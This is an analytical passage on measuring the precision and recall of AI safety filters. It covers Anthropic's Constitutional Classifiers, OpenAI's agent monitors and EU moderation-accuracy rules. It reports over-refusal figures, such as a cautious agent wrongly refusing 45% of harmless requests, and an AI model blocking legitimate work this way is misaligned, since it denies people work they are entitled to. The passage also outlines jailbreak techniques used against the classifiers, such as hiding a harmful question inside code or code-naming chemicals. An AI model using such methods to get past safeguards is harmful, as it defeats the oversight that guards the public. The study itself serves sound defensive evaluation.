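refusal rate = πR + (1 − π)F.

Precision is πR divided by this total, so nobody can calculate it from the refusal rate alone. If a filter refuses 0.05% of queries, or 500 in every million, and catches 95% of attacks, its precision still depends on how many of those million queries are attacks.

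| Attacks per million queries | Correct refusals | False alarms | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 490.5 | 0.049% | 1.9% |
| 100 | 95 | 405 | 0.041% | 19% |
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 0.0025% | 95% |

When attacks are rare, a low refusal rate means a low false-positive rate, because there can't be more false alarms than refusals. But precision could still have almost any value.

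A comparison of two filters on the same traffic is more useful. The precision of the new filter divided by that of the old one is

(new recall / old recall) × (old refusal rate / new refusal rate),

and prevalence cancels. A new filter that refuses fewer queries and misses no more attacks must therefore have higher precision, however rare attacks are.

### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

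*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes filters that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The developers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and prohibited kinds of content, and a language model generates training examples of each kind. Translation, paraphrase and known jailbreak styles add variety to the examples. One filter checks the user's prompt, and another scores Claude's answer as it appears and can stop it partway.

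The prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai. Anthropic offered rewards for finding a universal jailbreak for it, meaning a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the harmful questions in a field. Anthropic estimated that the 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the task. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail of an unrestricted model. But a filter with such a high refusal rate is unusable, so this result did not show that a practical filter could do as well.

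An improved version had a smaller underlying model, more training data and a longer list of harmless topics. It refused about 1.74% of traffic, and it let through fewer attacks than the prototype on a random tenth of the contest prompts. Both error rates seem to have fallen a long way. But the participants had designed those attacks against the prototype, and they might have found different weaknesses in the new version.

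Anthropic then built a version that covered only chemical weapons. Anthropic's summary post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports a test with 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts. The filters cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, stopping about 95% of the attacks that Claude alone would have let through. On 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points. The drop from 1.74% to 0.38% is partly due to the final version's narrower subject. The filters raised computing costs by 23.7%.

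Anthropic notes that the increase in refusals was not statistically significant, but that doesn't mean there was no increase. An increase of 0.38 percentage points in 5,000 conversations is 19 conversations. If the filters could only add refusals to those Claude made anyway, the filters caused all 19, and the plausible range for the true increase is roughly 0.2 to 0.6 points.

A comparison with untrained filters is more informative. Sharma and colleagues also built untrained filters by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model, written instructions for the same task. They tried the instructions alone, with step-by-step reasoning and with 32 examples. The trained filters blocked more attacks, added fewer refusals and cost less to run than any of these. All the filters faced the same tests, so differences in traffic or attacks can't explain the result.

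Including harmless examples in the training data improved the filters' ability to catch attacks by more than 40%. These examples covered ordinary chemistry, such as cooking and cleaning products, and crimes unrelated to chemistry, which the filters were not supposed to block. Sharma and colleagues set the cutoffs to catch as many attacks as possible within fixed limits on false positives. A filter that gives harmless texts lower scores can use a lower cutoff within those limits, so training it on harmless texts can raise recall.

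Some users face much higher refusal rates than the average. The chemical-weapons filters wrongly flagged 1.50% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad academic test, but 26.05% of those from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. On 1,000 harmless chemistry conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, the filters blocked 3.4%, on top of the 3.6% that Claude itself refused. If 1% of Claude.ai traffic resembled the GPQA questions, that traffic would account for 0.26 points of the 0.38-point increase in the average refusal rate. Larger filters had fewer false positives on these questions at the same level of protection, so some of the errors probably came from the filters' limited knowledge of chemistry.

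The 95% figure also overstates protection against people who adapt. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a version of the system to the public for a week. The 339 participants who got past at least one question made more than 300,000 attempts. Four got detailed answers to all eight questions, and Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. The contest was easier than a real attack in two ways: an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have responded to the attacks.

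### What changed in the 2026 system

The first system read prompts and answers separately, and attackers learned to exploit this. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods. An attacker can scatter the pieces of a harmful question through a long computer program and ask Claude to assemble and answer it, or have Claude replace the names of chemicals with harmless words so that the answer reads like a recipe. Such disguises can also make the answers worse, and two of them reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%.

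Anthropic first replaced the separate filters with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. A recipe that looks harmless by itself can look harmful when read after a prompt that assigns code names to its ingredients.

The next change was to filter in two stages. A filter that needs little computing screens every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate one, which makes the decision. A false alarm in the first stage only adds some computing, so the cutoff there can be low. The second stage removes most of the false alarms. But it never receives the attacks that the first stage misses, so overall recall is the product of the two stages' recalls. If the first catches 98% of attacks and the second catches 95% of those, the system catches 93%.

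Anthropic replaced the first-stage filter with a probe on Claude's internal activations, like those Google DeepMind tested for Gemini. During training, the probe averages its scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word can't trigger it. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which combines the probe's score with a separate classifier's score, weighting them almost equally. The system refuses 0.05% of all queries, so about one in 110 of the exchanges that reach the second stage ends in a refusal.

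| System | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attack queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Refusal rate on production traffic | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompts and answers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.01871 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Two stages with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

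A high-risk vulnerability is a method that gets answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer. The vulnerability rate therefore measures how often people who try many attacks find one that works on most of the questions, not the filter's miss rate.

### Which steps improved both errors

The exchange classifier reduced both vulnerabilities and refusals but used 50% more compute. The refusal rate fell by almost half, so precision nearly doubled if the traffic was similar and recall did not fall. Cunningham and colleagues also set the cutoffs of both systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, so the new system's extra protection did not come from flagging more of those conversations. The filter probably improved because it had more information, though the larger model now reading Claude's answers may also have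 contributed.

Moving to two stages hardly changed either error rate but cut the system's compute use by a factor of 5.4. Much of the saving came from a newer model and more efficient software. The new second-stage classifier, run alone, already used only a third as much compute as the exchange classifier.

Adding the probe cut the system's compute use by another factor of eight. The measured vulnerability rate fell, but the refusal rate rose from 0.036% to 0.050%. On the same traffic, recall would have had to rise by 39% to keep precision from falling, which is impossible if the two-stage system already caught more than 72% of attacks. Precision therefore probably fell at this step, although protection may have improved. The final system still had fewer vulnerabilities, refused less often and used far less compute than the original separate filters.

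Adding a probe to a separate classifier can also improve recall without adding false alarms on ordinary conversations. Cunningham and colleagues tested several filters on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attack contests, with every cutoff set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. The combination let through fewer attacks than either filter alone, because the two tended to make different mistakes. They chose the weights on the test data, which favours the combination, but equal weights worked nearly as well. At the same WildChat refusal rate, the probe by itself flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

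The evidence on vulnerabilities is weaker than it looks in the table. If the first two systems had the same true vulnerability rate, there would be about a 25% chance of a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier. For the three newer systems combined, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, the corresponding chance is about 4%. Both calculations treat queries as independent, but one skilled attacker may have found several of the vulnerabilities.

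The contests also involved systems protecting different Claude models, and for the last two Anthropic changed the rewards and replaced half of the target questions. Anthropic counted queries only from participants who had more than 5% of their queries refused, so each filter's behaviour affected the number of queries in its denominator. Expert testers outside the contest did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with considerable effort and automated tools.

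Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system. The 87% comes from comparing that rate with the 0.38-point increase in the 2025 test, which involved different filters and traffic. The drop is 32% when measured from the older design in the table, which refused 0.073% of queries. The summary also describes 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, while Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused. If all the refused queries had been harmless, the filter's precision would have been zero.

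Despite these weaknesses, Anthropic's records are the strongest evidence from practice that higher recall need not reduce precision. The best support comes from the exchange classifier and the earlier comparison between trained and untrained filters, because in both cases protection improved while refusals fell.

### OpenAI's published monitor results

OpenAI has published precision and recall for some of its filters, which it calls monitors. The *Operator System Card* (2025) covers an agent that uses a web browser on a person's behalf. A monitor pauses the agent when a screen appears to contain a prompt injection. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers a later agent with two monitors for biological threats. The first identifies text about biology, and the second reasons about whether that text is dangerous.

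| Monitor | Recall | Precision | Test material | Source of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 99% | 90% | 77 attacks from red-teaming sessions | Not stated |
| Biology topic | 96.0% | 73.7% | Texts representing production traffic, number not stated | Synthetic |
| Biological threat | 83.8% | 64.7% | Deliberately difficult texts, number not stated | Biology experts |

The injection monitor missed one of the 77 attacks, so its true recall on similar attacks could plausibly be as low as 93%. OpenAI also reports that the monitor flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens from normal use, a false-positive rate of 0.34%. At that rate, precision would be 90% only if about 3% of screens contained an injection, and it would fall to 23% if one in 1,000 did.

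Longer tasks carry a higher risk of a false alarm, as do longer documents scanned in pieces. If errors were independent, about 29% of harmless tasks with 100 screens would trigger at least one false alarm. A pause is less harmful than a refusal because the user can check the screen and continue, but users who see frequent false alarms could learn to continue without checking.

After testers found new attacks in one session, OpenAI raised the monitor's recall from 79% to 99% in a day. The card gives no false-positive rate from before the update, so it is unclear whether the monitor got better at recognising the attacks or just began flagging more content in general.

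The biology topic monitor's precision is the share of flagged texts that are about biology, whether or not they are dangerous. Most biology is harmless, so the monitor's precision as a detector of threats would be far lower. This lower precision is acceptable in a first stage that only passes texts on to the next, and OpenAI chose the monitor's cutoff to give at least 95% recall.

The threat monitor makes the final decision, so its false alarms affect users directly. Its test included jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed, along with borderline questions. If half the test cases were dangerous, a recall of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7% would imply that it flagged 46% of the harmless ones. If a third were dangerous, it would have flagged 23%. Neither rate applies to ordinary biology questions, which are much easier to classify. OpenAI says that it deliberately prioritised recall over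 precision and that the monitors will sometimes block safe uses.

### Legitimate work that filters block

Operator's refusals come from the model itself, which OpenAI had made especially cautious. In OpenAI's tests, it gave unsafe answers to 8% of a set of difficult harmful requests, compared with 20% for GPT-4o. But it also wrongly refused 45% of the harmless requests in a standard test, compared with 10% for GPT-4o. Anthropic's exchange classifier improved safety without such a large increase in refusals of harmless requests.

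People whose job is to find weaknesses in software face the same problem. In its 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI says that the model's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges that the new safeguards can get in the way of harmless users, and lets people retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model.

The tenfold increase does not by itself show better detection. On similar traffic, higher recall can explain the whole increase only if the earlier safeguards caught at most 10% of attacks; if they caught more, some of the increase must be false alarms or activity that OpenAI previously allowed. Better information may also have contributed. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI added classifiers for GPT-5.6 that read internal activations, as Anthropic's probe does.

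Some requests can't be classified correctly from their text alone. The commentator thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*, argues that asking a model for defensive work on software gets it to do much of what an attacker needs. His example is a jailbreak of Fable, an Anthropic model, in which someone asked it to fix some code. If one in 50 people who send a particular request is an attacker, blocking that request gives a precision of 2%, and allowing it lets every such attacker through. More training on the text can't improve this, because the harmless and harmful requests are identical.

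Information about the user can help a filter when the text alone is not enough. OpenAI's card for ChatGPT agent describes a planned programme that gives vetted customers in biodefence and the life sciences more detailed answers, while still blocking help with weapons. This could reduce false alarms among those customers without changing the filter for everyone else, but it would not help a student or an independent researcher who can't get approval. More people can use the option to retry on a weaker model. That option makes a false alarm less disruptive, which justifies a lower cutoff, though how much it helps depends on whether the weaker model can do the task.

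### Accuracy and appeals on social platforms

Under Article 15 of the Digital Services Act, platforms must publish the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Under Article 42, very large platforms must break these figures down by official EU language, which could reveal a filter that works well in English and badly in Maltese. But the Act does not define accuracy, so a platform can choose among measures that give very different impressions.

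Suppose 2,000 of a platform's one million posts are hate speech. Its filter removes 2,000 posts, of which 1,500 are hate speech and 500 are not. Writers appeal against 10% of the wrongful removals and 2% of the correct ones, and reviewers decide every appeal correctly. That gives 80 appeals, of which 50 succeed.

| Possible measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Share of all decisions that are correct | 99.9% |
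| Share of removals that stand after appeals | 97.5% |
| Precision | 75% |
| Recall | 75% |
| Share of appeals that fail | 37.5% |

A platform could truthfully call either of the first two figures its accuracy, even though a quarter of its removals are wrong. Wei and colleagues propose reporting precision and recall separately, which would avoid this problem if the platform measured both on a random sample of posts that people had labelled.

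Appeals reveal some mistakes. If reviewers reverse only wrongful removals, the share of removals that were wrong is at least as large as the share reversed. In the example, reviewers reversed 2.5% of removals but 25% were wrong, because most people whose posts were wrongly removed did not appeal. A platform that made appeals easier would appear less accurate. If people appealed 20% of wrongful removals, the share of removals that stood would fall from 97.5% to 95%, although the filter had not changed.

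The share of appeals that succeed has the opposite bias, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. A success rate of 62.5% therefore does not mean that 62.5% of removals are wrong. Appeal rates also differ between groups. A business that depends on its account has more reason to appeal than a teenager who has lost one comment, and people who write in a minority language may find the process harder.

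Appeals against removals reveal nothing about harmful posts that the filter missed. The Act also lets people who report a post challenge a decision to leave it up. These challenges can identify some of the missed posts, but only those that someone noticed and reported.

AI companies do not usually offer an appeal against a single refusal. Retries are a poor substitute for appeals data, because attackers rephrase blocked prompts just as frustrated users do. To estimate precision, a company would need people to label a random sample of refused queries. A sample of 500 would give an estimate accurate to within about 4 percentage points, and even a filter that refuses only one query in 2,000 would soon refuse that many.

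### Missed attacks and changing traffic

Measuring recall on live traffic is much harder. Suppose there are 100 attacks in a million queries and the filter misses half of them. If reviewers label 10,000 randomly chosen queries that passed, they have a 61% chance of finding no attacks. If the filter misses only five, the chance is 95%. Finding none would therefore barely distinguish a recall of 50% from one of 95%.

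A two-stage system makes some missed attacks easier to find, because reviewers can concentrate on exchanges that the first stage flagged and the second stage allowed. If the first stage flags 5.5% of traffic and all 50 missed attacks are in that group, labelling 10,000 exchanges from it would reveal about nine of them. Attacks that the first stage missed would still be nearly impossible to find by labelling. The operator has to estimate their number from deliberate test attacks, and the results depend on the attackers' skill and persistence.

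Outsiders can rarely check these figures. Sharma and colleagues left out some details of their method for security reasons, and OpenAI withholds information that could help attackers. The concern is legitimate, but withholding information also lets companies choose which results to publish. An independent auditor could label private samples of refused and accepted queries and publish only the rates, the sample sizes and the definition of harm.

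The rates also change with the traffic, even if the filter stays the same. A chemist who gets several refusals may stop asking about chemistry or move to another service, which lowers the refusal rate and the measured false-positive rate. Attackers may also leave, which lowers precision, or disguise their prompts, which lowers recall. Anthropic measured the 0.05% rate in a shadow deployment, where a filter scores live queries without blocking them. The figure therefore doesn't reflect how users would react to the new filter's refusals, such as by rephrasing a question and trying again.
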